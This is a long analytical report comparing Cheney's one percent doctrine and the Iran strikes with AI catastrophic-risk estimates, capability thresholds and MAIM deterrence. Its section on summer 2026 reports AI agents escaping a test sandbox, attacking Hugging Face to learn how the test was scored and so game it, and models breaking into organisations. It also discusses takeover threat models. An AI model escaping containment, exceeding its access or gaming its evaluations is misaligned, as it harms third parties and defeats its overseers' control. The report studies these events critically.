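Obama ordered about ten times as many drone strikes outside conventional battlefields as Bush had. In May 2013 he signed guidance on when the government could carry them out, and the White House published a summary. Officials needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill civilians. The target also had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible.

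As a standard of proof, near certainty is the opposite of the one percent doctrine, but the two rules apply to different facts. Cheney's threshold concerns whether a threat is real, while Obama's concerned whether the missile would hit the right person and spare bystanders, which affects *e* and *H* in the break-even test. The summary did not require near certainty that the target was dangerous. A Justice Department paper that leaked that February had already broadened the meaning of "imminent", arguing that the government did not need clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future. So in principle, an official could follow both rules at once, acting on a slight suspicion that a man was plotting an attack as long as it was nearly certain that the strike would hit him and no bystanders.

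A fixed demand for near certainty can go wrong in the same way as a fixed one percent threshold. Suppose a strike has a 30 percent chance of killing two bystanders, and the target has a 10 percent chance of killing a hundred people if he escapes. The strike would cause 0.6 civilian deaths on average and prevent ten, but the guidance would forbid it unless the president made an exception. There are still good reasons for a high bar. Officials tend to overrate the reliability of their intelligence, as they did over Iraq, and many people think a government may not kill bystanders just because doing so would save more lives on average.

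Practice often fell short of this standard. In December 2013 a drone attacked a wedding procession in Yemen and killed 12 people, and Human Rights Watch concluded that some, and possibly all, were civilians. In January 2015 a strike in Pakistan killed an American and an Italian held hostage by al-Qaeda, after hundreds of hours of surveillance had shown no sign of them. A few errors do not prove that officials broke the rule, since if near certainty means 95 percent, about five strikes in a hundred would still go wrong. The error rate matters more, but it is disputed. In 2016 the government said that 473 strikes from 2009 to 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 civilians, while independent groups estimated several hundred. Both counts include years before the guidance, which did not apply to war zones such as Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria.

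President Donald Trump replaced the guidance in 2017. His rules no longer required the target to be an imminent threat to Americans, and they let commanders approve more strikes without White House sign-off. They still generally required near certainty that civilians would not be harmed, but the next administration found that in some countries they allowed a lower standard, "reasonable certainty", for adult men. President Joe Biden restored the stricter rules in October 2022.

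In August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American troops, the military struck a car under the reasonable certainty standard, believing it carried another bomb. The missile killed the driver, an aid worker, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The fear of a second attack was well founded, but officers had mistaken ordinary errands for preparations. After Trump returned to office in 2025, he loosened the rules again. Starting that September, American forces also attacked boats in the Caribbean that the administration said were carrying drugs, killing people who could otherwise have been punished only after a trial.

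### Why Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025

Iran's nuclear programme posed a danger much closer to the one Cheney had feared. The IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. A bomb normally needs about 90 percent, and the 2015 agreement, which Trump abandoned in 2018, set a limit of 3.67 percent. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran could turn this stock into enough weapons-grade uranium for nine bombs in three weeks (quoted in Taipei Times, 2025).

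In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told senators that the agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. Israel attacked Iran on June 13. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran had taken steps to make its uranium into weapons and could have a bomb within a year, perhaps within months. The Cipher Brief's *What Was Trump Thinking When He Ordered the Strike on Iran* recounts that Trump told reporters a few days later that Iran was "very close" to a bomb, although his own agencies had assessed that it had not decided to build one. Trump said he did not care what Gabbard had said. On June 22, Iranian time, American aircraft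 bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and cruise missiles from an American submarine struck the nuclear complex at Isfahan.

Some of the officials who appeared to disagree were answering different questions. *The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank, reports that CIA director John Ratcliffe, the American commander in the region and Israeli intelligence all agreed that Iran had the components to make a bomb quickly. That judgment was about capability, while Gabbard's was mainly about intention, so an official could accept both. The American intelligence agencies, which had overstated what Iraq possessed in 2002, were more cautious in 2025 than the president, who overruled them in public.

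According to the Stimson Center's *Israel’s Strategic Consensus on Iran and Its Risks*, the principle that Israel should judge threats by what an enemy can demonstrably do, not by what it declares, hardened after Hamas's surprise attack of October 7, 2023. This principle partly resembles the one percent doctrine. The chance of an Iranian nuclear attack is the chance that Iran can build a bomb, multiplied by the chance that it decides to, multiplied by the chance that it then uses the bomb or gives it away. The first chance was high and well documented, but judging by capability alone treats the other two as certain too, which the ordinary test does not permit.

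### Whether this was the one percent doctrine

Years earlier, the journalist Robert Parry had complained that Israeli hardliners and American neoconservatives, who were pressing for an attack on Iran, wanted to return to the one percent doctrine. Berg-Cross quotes him in a 2012 blog post. After the attacks, commentators more often cited other precedents. TRT World's *From Iraq to Iran* compared the American claim of a "preemptive strike" with Bush's argument for invading Iraq. The Jerusalem Post (2025) said Trump had embraced Israel's Begin doctrine, under which Israel will not let a hostile state obtain weapons of mass destruction. Prime Minister Menachem Begin announced it after the 1981 raid on Osirak.

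The Begin doctrine fits better than Cheney's. It concerns states visibly working towards a weapon and includes no probability, while Cheney was describing a handful of scientists and a danger he thought improbable. The main reason to reject the comparison with Cheney is that inspectors had weighed Iran's uranium. On June 12, the day before Israel attacked, the IAEA's board had also found Iran in breach of its obligations for failing to explain undeclared nuclear material. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Israel and the US strike Iran* (2026) goes further and calls the attacks a tragedy that Tehran brought on itself through years of choices.

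These are good reasons to put the probability of an Iranian bomb far above one percent, but they do not by themselves show that bombing was the right response. Like Cheney in his public case for war with Iraq, Trump claimed that the threat was close and did not say that a small chance was enough to justify an attack.

### The effect on the programme and on inspections

The June 2025 attacks did severe damage. The Washington Examiner's *The Twelve-Day War, twelve months later* (2026) cites an Israeli institute's finding that they destroyed around 15,000 centrifuges at Natanz, and its estimate that Iran would need at least one to two years to recover. In *Unilateral war won't build a safer world*, Zakaria reports that most of the experts he consulted also said one to two years. An early American military assessment had suggested only a few months. According to the Arms Control Association,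 a research group that supports arms control agreements, Iran kept its knowledge, its ability to make centrifuges, a third underground enrichment site and the 60 percent uranium. Iranian and American negotiators had been due to meet in Oman when Israel attacked.

A delay is worth less if the attack makes the enemy more determined. The Arms Control Association's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* (2025) warned of this. Suppose, for illustration, that without an attack Iran had a 10 percent chance each year of deciding to build a bomb, or 41 percent over five years. If bombing makes that decision impossible for two years but raises the annual chance above 16 percent after that, Iran becomes more likely to decide to build one within five years than if nobody had attacked. Over ten years, an annual chance of just over 12 percent after the delay would be enough. The attackers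 can bomb again whenever Iran rebuilds, but they incur *C* + *H* each time.

Inspectors lost most of what they had known about Iran's nuclear program. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. Inspectors were due to visit on June 13, but the bombing began that day, and they have never seen the plant. An IAEA report, published by the Iranian news site Tabnak as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), describes what followed. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume, but Iran declared the agreement dead on November 20.

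A year later inspectors still had access only to the Bushehr power station. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that on November 13, 2026 the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its nuclear material for peaceful use. The agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in twenty years. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the agency's growing worry about Isfahan. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The IAEA has not found that Iran is building a bomb. But the best argument for the attack relied on inspectors' measurements of the uranium, and nobody outside Iran has been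 able to measure it since.

### The war of 2026

Israel and the United States attacked again on February 28, 2026. According to the Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), Netanyahu had pressed for a major assault for months and came to the White House on February 11, and Trump approved the operation after a series of meetings. This time Trump relied even less on evidence of an imminent bomb. In New York Times coverage that The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, David Sanger noted that Trump made little effort to argue that an immediate threat had prompted the attack, and did not try to show that Iran was closer to a weapon. Trump did claim that Iran was developing missiles that would before long have the range to hit American territory. In a 2025 assessment, however, the Defense Intelligence Agency had found that Iran had not decided to pursue such a missile.

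Christopher Preble, in the Stimson Center's *Experts React* (2026), called the attack on Iran a "premeditated, preventive war". On the public evidence he is right, because attacking a country that might build a bomb later does not meet the *Caroline* test. The opening strikes killed senior Iranian officials, and Iran announced that it would close the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes. Oil prices rose about 5 percent in the first days, according to a speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing*.

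The war also revived the danger that an attack will scatter the weapons it is meant to remove. The Taipei Times (2026) warns that if Iran's government fell, its uranium could disappear, as 3,000 to 12,000 of Libya's shoulder-launched missiles did after 2011. Iran's 441 kilograms of enriched uranium is more than fifty times the highly enriched uranium in all the thefts the IAEA recorded from 1993 to 2006, although a bomb-maker would need more of it than of weapons-grade material. Lack of such material was al-Qaeda's main obstacle in 2001, so officials who feared that terrorists might get a nuclear weapon should have counted this risk against the war. Some reports suggest the uranium is still under rubble, which would make the risk small for now, but nobody can confirm that without inspectors.

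*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) examines Iran's years as a threshold state, one that could build a bomb quickly but had not done so. In theory that position deters enemies, because they fear that an attack would prompt the state to build a bomb. It can also invite a preventive attack, as it did in Iran's case. A government in the same position could conclude that it should give up enrichment, or that it should build a bomb in secret without stopping at the threshold.

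### Cheney's reputation after his death

Cheney died on November 3, 2025, between the two attacks on Iran. Most of the reassessments that followed were about presidential power. In *On Dick Cheney*, Savage argues that Cheney's efforts to expand it prepared the way for Trump, although the two men became enemies. Suskind made a similar argument in the New York Times. According to AlterNet's *Why Americans refused to believe Dick Cheney about Trump*, he wrote that Cheney had drawn up a playbook for acting outside the law, and that a "false case for war" had helped destroy Americans' trust in their leaders. Misleading the public about the probability of a threat is different from what Suskind criticized in his book, which was treating that probability as irrelevant.

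*How Dick Cheney's Lack of Restraint Paved the Way for Donald Trump* (2025) names the doctrine and calls it a philosophy of hypervigilant preemption. It also credits Cheney with foresight for warning of terrorist attacks on American soil months before September 11. He was right about that danger, but that does not justify treating every later possibility as certain. Ackerman (2025), in *His Works Completed, Dick Cheney, Mass Murderer of Iraqis and American Democracy*, saw Cheney's legacy in the attacks on boats in the Caribbean. An admirer, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *In Memory of Richard B. Cheney*, rejected the picture of him as a cold man who never thought about the toll of battle.

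Before the war with Iran, Brandon Weichert argued in the American Spectator essay *Cheney’s One-Percent Doctrine Lives On* that leaders of both parties still shared Cheney's fear of the outside world. He warned that the damage done in Iraq might soon force the United States into a regional war with Iran, and he expected Trump to restore restraint as president.

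## What triggers action on AI: stated probabilities and warning thresholds, 2023–2026

Since 2023 many AI researchers have warned that systems more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone, or leave humanity permanently without power over its future. No such disaster has ever happened, just as no terrorist had set off a nuclear bomb in 2001, and some writers have been reminded of Cheney. The Right Questions' *The 1% Trap* (2026), an anonymous podcast episode, makes the comparison by name. It argues that people worried about AI used the small chance of catastrophe to urge careful development, and that governments then borrowed the argument to justify limits on open models, export controls on chips and emergency powers. The episode names no particular government or measure, so the claim is hard to check. In an online forum, a commenter adapted Cheney's sentence with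 approval, replacing the bomb with human extinction by AI. Another replied that if the chance were only one percent, other dangers would deserve the effort more.

Apart from these remarks, the comparison in this section is this report's own. Senator Bernie Sanders came close to the doctrine's form in November 2026 without mentioning it. According to Common Dreams, he said that if leading scientists feared losing control of AI, "shouldn't we do everything in our power to prevent it?" Taken literally, this makes the danger a reason to act and sets no limit on the response. But Sanders was citing Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, and Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent is far above Cheney's one percent threshold.

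### How high the estimates are

The broadest evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the group's latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three wordings of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

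Some individuals have given higher estimates. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both of gambling with people's lives. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, then gave his own estimate in support. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers interviews with twelve current and former employees of the big laboratories, including Neel Nanda, who called his own figure absurdly high. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects two of the highest figures. Paul Christiano, who headed safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026 and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, set out his view in three public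 lectures in November 2026.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, median | 10% | extinction or lasting loss of human power | none given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI killing all humans | a decade |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | extinction | a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | extinction | none given |
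| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | extinction | none given |
| Paul Christiano | about 50% | AI takeover | if developers build AI as fast as they can |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (reported) | 70% | extinction | three years, with no regulation or coordinated slowdown |

These estimates cover different events, so they cannot be averaged. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He thinks many people would probably die, but some could survive. He expects the risk to be below 50 percent with realistic policies, though still "exceptionally high".

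*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They judged that, if nothing changed, 18 of the 24 had a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. Some hurricanes have cost that much, and a lower threshold means that more events count as catastrophes. The experts expected pragmatic safeguards to reduce the number of risks above 10 percent to five.

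Treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty multiplies the expected loss by a hundred. Doing the same with a 10 percent chance multiplies it by ten, and with a 50 percent chance by two. The accusation that people who fear AI are inflating a tiny chance therefore does not apply to most of those in the table. Nor does it apply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who thinks disaster is close to certain if companies build superhuman AI with present methods.

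Treating a small chance as a certainty also matters less when the possible loss is human extinction. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so a 10 percent chance of it is an expected loss of 800 million deaths. A regulation that removed only a hundredth of that risk would avert eight million deaths on average. An official who treated extinction as certain would count 80 million, but either figure would justify almost any regulation that governments are considering. The exceptions are responses that could themselves cause a catastrophe. For other responses, the decision depends on whether the 10 percent is a real estimate.

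Some advocates do base their case on a one percent chance. *The basic argument for AI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that reasonable people should allow at least a one percent chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will arrive within five years. The chance of catastrophe is smaller, and would be 0.1 percent if one such arrival in ten ended in disaster. A commenter objected that anyone claiming even one percent needs evidence, because the starting estimate for any particular decade should be very low.

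### Where the numbers come from

The people who give these estimates do not claim to have calculated them. Hinton said of the risk, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," in an interview quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Christiano said there is no quantitative model or set of similar past events to consult, and any number is a subjective opinion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts have no track record in predicting AI of this kind, so nobody can check how good their judgment is.

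For its survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at leading venues, and about 10 percent replied. Researchers who were already worried may have been more willing to answer, though Portfolio notes that the companies building the most advanced systems are probably underrepresented because they publish less. Small changes in wording can also change the answers greatly. The researchers gave a median date of 2042 when asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked when every occupation could be automated.

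Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the previous round of the AI Impacts survey for promoting the idea of extinction by asking about it. AI Impacts replied in its *FAQ* that it had randomly assigned different versions of the question, and that every version produced a median of 5 or 10 percent. This is good evidence that the exact phrasing mattered little, but it does not show that researchers would have raised extinction unprompted. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely.

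The two results are compatible, because a person can put a 10 percent chance on a disaster and still worry more about something else. But it is strange to believe in a 10 percent chance of extinction and rank it below deepfakes, which 83 percent of the survey's respondents found substantially or extremely concerning. When asked what global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster one, and the same share chose a slower one. Some of those who chose faster may think that speed does not affect the risk, or that the benefits are worth it. Others may have given a number without considering what it implied.

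The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent before it began, compared with 16.2 percent among researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, and the two groups' questions were worded slightly differently. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the question and attributes their answers partly to training data that includes the published polls. A model can therefore answer 10 percent without adding any new evidence. People also repeat one another, so a hundred experts who all say 10 percent may represent far fewer than a hundred independent judgments.

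People also drop caveats when they repeat the figure, as the intelligence agencies did when they wrote the public version of the Iraq estimate. On the programme covered by TVW, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, described the median view as a 10 percent chance that the technology "kills us all", but the question had also covered outcomes in which people survive without power.

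From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues that people wrongly treat one percent as the minimum probability for anything they cannot rule out. Twenty tossed coins all land heads about once in a million tries, and a catastrophe that needs many things to go wrong may be just as unlikely. This is a good reason not to pick one percent out of politeness. But multiplying the probabilities of the steps in this way works only if the steps are independent and there is only one path to catastrophe. If there were ten independent paths, each with a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the total chance would be about 40 percent.

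Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who have spent their careers disputing environmental predictions of apocalypse and say they have no special knowledge of AI, ask critics to examine the routes to extinction one by one. They think the stated probabilities look more precise than the reasoning behind them. They criticize a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads but found it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to end human life. They ask why an AI able to commandeer factories for that purpose could not make more warheads. They also regard extinction as the wrong standard, since a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions would be unthinkable even if humanity survived it.

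Bloomberg's editorial board, in The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, observes that extinction scenarios are far from an expert consensus and calls for prudence, including outside audits and mandatory disclosure of dangerous capabilities. The board is right about the lack of consensus, but that is a weak argument for a low probability. Half the surveyed researchers gave 10 percent or more and half gave less, so an official who averaged their estimates would still get a figure well above one percent.

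Other writers accept a high probability but deny that it settles what to do. *Varieties of Doom* imagines someone in 1900 who put a 20 percent chance on disaster from the greenhouse effect, and argues that this person could still reasonably have opposed a ban on industrial machinery. In the break-even test, the ban's *C* + *H* would have been enormous. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He called that September for slower development, so he is asking for costly precautions without treating the danger as certain.

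### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to SMARTmania's summary of their findings, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could beat it. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

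Christiano thinks the field has since seen roughly what one would expect shortly before something very bad. According to his host's summary of the lectures, the agents followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. The main differences were that they did not see people as obstacles and did not seek complete control. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as now seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. According to Longterm Wiki, he had earlier put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. That figure is not directly comparable with his coin flip, which assumes the fastest possible development.

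A Breakthrough Journal article describes the same attack as learned behaviour. It says training had rewarded cheating that went unnoticed, and OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a poorly secured enclosure, with its usual safeguards switched off. It finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and no clear evidence of dangerous behaviour in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. Bloomberg's editors likewise blame flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices can correct.

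The two accounts agree on most of the facts. An agent does not need a will of its own to do harm, and Christiano also traces the danger to training that rewards high scores. They disagree about what the attack implies about later systems. Suppose someone put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent before July. If the attack was twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, the estimate should rise to about 18 percent, and if it was five times as likely, to about 36 percent. If careless testing would have produced the attack equally often in both worlds, the estimate should stay at 10 percent. Christiano's reading implies that the attack was much more likely in a world heading for catastrophe, while the sceptics' reading implies that it was about equally likely in both.

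The sceptics are right that a system with a safeguard switched off is a poor guide to how a protected system behaves. But leading developers made these mistakes while testing for this kind of danger, and a catastrophe could also begin with a mistake. That is a reason to put the ratio somewhat above one, but it doesn't support any particular value. Analysts before the Iraq war treated ambiguous reports as confirmation, and an observer who treats every AI accident as an early sign of takeover could make the same error.

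The AI Impacts survey cannot show whether the incidents changed expert opinion, because its respondents answered nineteen months earlier. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Only a third had preferred a slower pace in December 2024, but the two surveys may have differed in their respondents and questions.

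A shock can also change policy without much changing anyone's estimate of the risk. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* points out that September 11 empowered officials who already wanted to remove Saddam Hussein, though Iraq had no part in the attacks. Its author suggests that an AI disaster short of extinction could lead to extreme measures that have little to do with what went wrong.

### Capability thresholds and "cannot rule out"

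Since 2023, several AI companies have adopted capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have committed to stronger safeguards, without waiting for agreement on the probability of catastrophe. The thresholds replace the question of how likely AI is to cause a disaster, which nobody can answer, with questions that testers can at least investigate, such as whether a system could help a novice make a biological weapon.

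Anthropic acted on such a threshold when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold was the ability to help people with basic technical training obtain or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, Anthropic asked volunteers to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet, though the trial tested only planning, which is far short of making a weapon. Anthropic said it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold but, unlike with earlier models, could not rule it out. It therefore added filters to block dangerous questions and answers, and tightened its security against theft of the model.

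OpenAI uses two main risk levels, "High" for systems that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" for those that could open entirely new ones. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk, saying it had no definitive evidence that the system met the definition but was acting as a precaution. It took the same approach to cyberattacks with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. On August 7, Reuters reported that OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and that it had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On September 1 OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and limited access to its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

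"Cannot rule out" is close to the CIA analyst's answer that, in Tenet's account, prompted Cheney's remark. In both cases, being unable to exclude the danger was enough to trigger a response. The developers' rule also requires evidence that a system is safe, much as the Bush administration put the burden of proof on Iraq.

A developer is in a much better position than Iraq was to meet that burden, because it has the system, can run the same test thousands of times, and can let outsiders repeat it. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a classification in less than four weeks, while the doubt about Iraq's weapons ended only after an invasion. A safeguard also does far less damage than a war if the fear proves false. In research Anthropic published in early 2025, filters of this type made a model refuse 0.38 percentage points more ordinary requests and raised computing needs by about 24 percent.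 If, for example, filters cost 200 million dollars a year and stopped half of all attacks that would each kill 100,000 people, they would break even at an annual chance of attack of 0.04 percent, valuing a life at 10 million dollars. Under those assumptions, a developer that waited for a one percent chance would act too late.

The comparison with Iraq is less reassuring in other respects. Tests can show that a system has an ability more easily than they can show that it lacks one, because testers may not have found the right way to draw it out. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to work out how a test was scored, which gives officials some reason to doubt a clean result. As systems improve, developers may never be able to rule out the lower thresholds, and the precautions would then become permanent. That is acceptable for a filter that imposes little burden. But OpenAI's Critical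 level calls for safeguards during development itself, which can mean stopping work, and "cannot rule out" covers a 2 percent chance as well as a 60 percent one. Developers have more need of the probability that the threshold was meant to replace when the safeguard is this burdensome.

AI developers also judge the danger of their own products, and they have reason to understate it because they want to sell them, whereas officials who wanted a war had reason to overstate the threat from Iraq. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that during the Cold War societies settled how much risk to accept from nuclear systems, but governments have not yet agreed on tolerable levels for AI. In the meantime, companies decide where a threshold lies and whether they have crossed it.

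### A legal duty to act without proof

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), by three law professors, argues that international law already requires governments to act on the risk of human extinction from AI. It starts from the claim that experts disagree about the probability of extinction but generally accept that it is not zero. It then argues that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and covers threats to humanity's existence, and that the right to life obliges states to protect people from such threats as well as to refrain from killing them. On this argument, a lack of proof does not entitle a state to delay regulating AI.

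The second step is the most contestable. Druzin and colleagues concede that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content, and the United States has long maintained that precaution is an approach governments may choose and not a binding rule. Their survey evidence is also imprecise. They say that researchers in a 2022 survey who thought AI could cause a disaster as bad as nuclear war put the odds of extinction at 10 percent or more, but their footnotes cite two different surveys.

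They also write that most experts who warn of extinction claim only that it cannot be discounted, not that it is highly probable. The estimates of September 2026 make that description look dated. But if it is right, the threshold for the legal duty is lower than Cheney's, because almost any danger has a probability above zero. Sunstein's rule for catastrophes of unknown probability would support a similar duty on narrower grounds. Mandatory testing or disclosure would easily meet its conditions on cost and side effects. A worldwide ban would need a much fuller defence than a probability merely above zero can provide.

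## Responses to AI risk that would create dangers of their own

Anyone arguing for a worldwide ban, or any other drastic response to AI, has to count the harm the response would do. Officials neglected this kind of harm before they invaded Iraq. Proposals for dealing with advanced AI range from outside audits to attacks on data centres, and several carry a risk of war. The worked examples in this section and the comparisons with Iraq and Cheney's rule are this report's own.

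### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published a paper on superintelligence and national security with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state racing to build superintelligence endangers its rivals because it may lose control of the system, which could harm everyone, or keep control and may gain the power to dominate everyone else. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, and according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the threat alone might deter it. The three called this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower dared to strike first because the other could still retaliate.

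MAIM is partly a forecast and partly advice. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, reads it as a prediction that great powers will use force to stop a rival's project. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* describes the paper as "a call to action" and urges policymakers to adopt it. States may well attack one another's laboratories even if that is a terrible idea, so evidence that they will is not evidence that the policy is wise.

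Critics doubt that the nuclear analogy holds. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line, hard to mistake for anything else. AI progress comes in steps, and nobody knows which one would be decisive. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that the proposal in its original form does not meet the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond. Governments may act too late if they wait for an unmistakable sign, but if they act on suspicion they may attack a project that would have produced only an ordinary improvement, such as a better chatbot.

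Governments may also misread each other. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), deterrence works only if each side believes that pressing ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation. A government will believe this mainly if it thinks the other side regards advanced AI as extremely dangerous or as a route to decisive power. A government that saw AI as an ordinary industry would not expect an attack on its data centres, and would probably treat one as plain aggression.

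AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is also harder to observe reliably than the proposal acknowledges. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think visibility is probably high for now, because training a leading system takes many thousands of specialised chips, but they warn that this could change. They also point out that security at the leading laboratories would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival governments to see in and interfere.

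*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a researcher at RAND, objects that MAIM's basic threat of sabotage is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. This objection is in tension with the fear of escalation. If governments cannot sabotage a project, MAIM will not slow anyone down, but it will not start a war either. The worst case is that a government's milder threats are ignored and it is frightened enough to use stronger ones.

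The proposal's defenders reply that the danger exists whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the claim that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, governments can only choose whether to manage the urge to sabotage. The proposed safeguards include clear escalation protocols, more openness about AI infrastructure, and data centres built away from cities. These would reduce misunderstandings and civilian deaths, but openness depends on the cooperation of a state that may have something to hide.

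*Against racing to AGI* concedes that a race without deterrence would also raise the risk of nuclear escalation, and does not claim to know which risk is greater. It adds that deterrence will probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep making advanced systems easier to build.

Whether sabotaging a rival's AI project would save lives on balance depends on how much it would reduce the danger. Suppose an attack has a 2 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills 200 million people, for an expected toll of four million deaths. If the project has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction, its expected toll is 80 million deaths, and the attack breaks even if it removes a twentieth of that danger. An official who treated extinction as certain would count eight billion deaths, and would approve the attack if it removed more than one two-thousandth of the danger.

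Sabotage would easily pass the ordinary test if it ended the danger permanently, but it might not if it only caused a delay. Another laboratory could do the same work a year later, and the attacked state could rebuild somewhere harder to see. Sabotage could also make it impossible to monitor the work, which deterrence depends on, much as the bombing of Iran ended inspectors' access to its uranium.

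### Fear of a rival's AI as a cause of war

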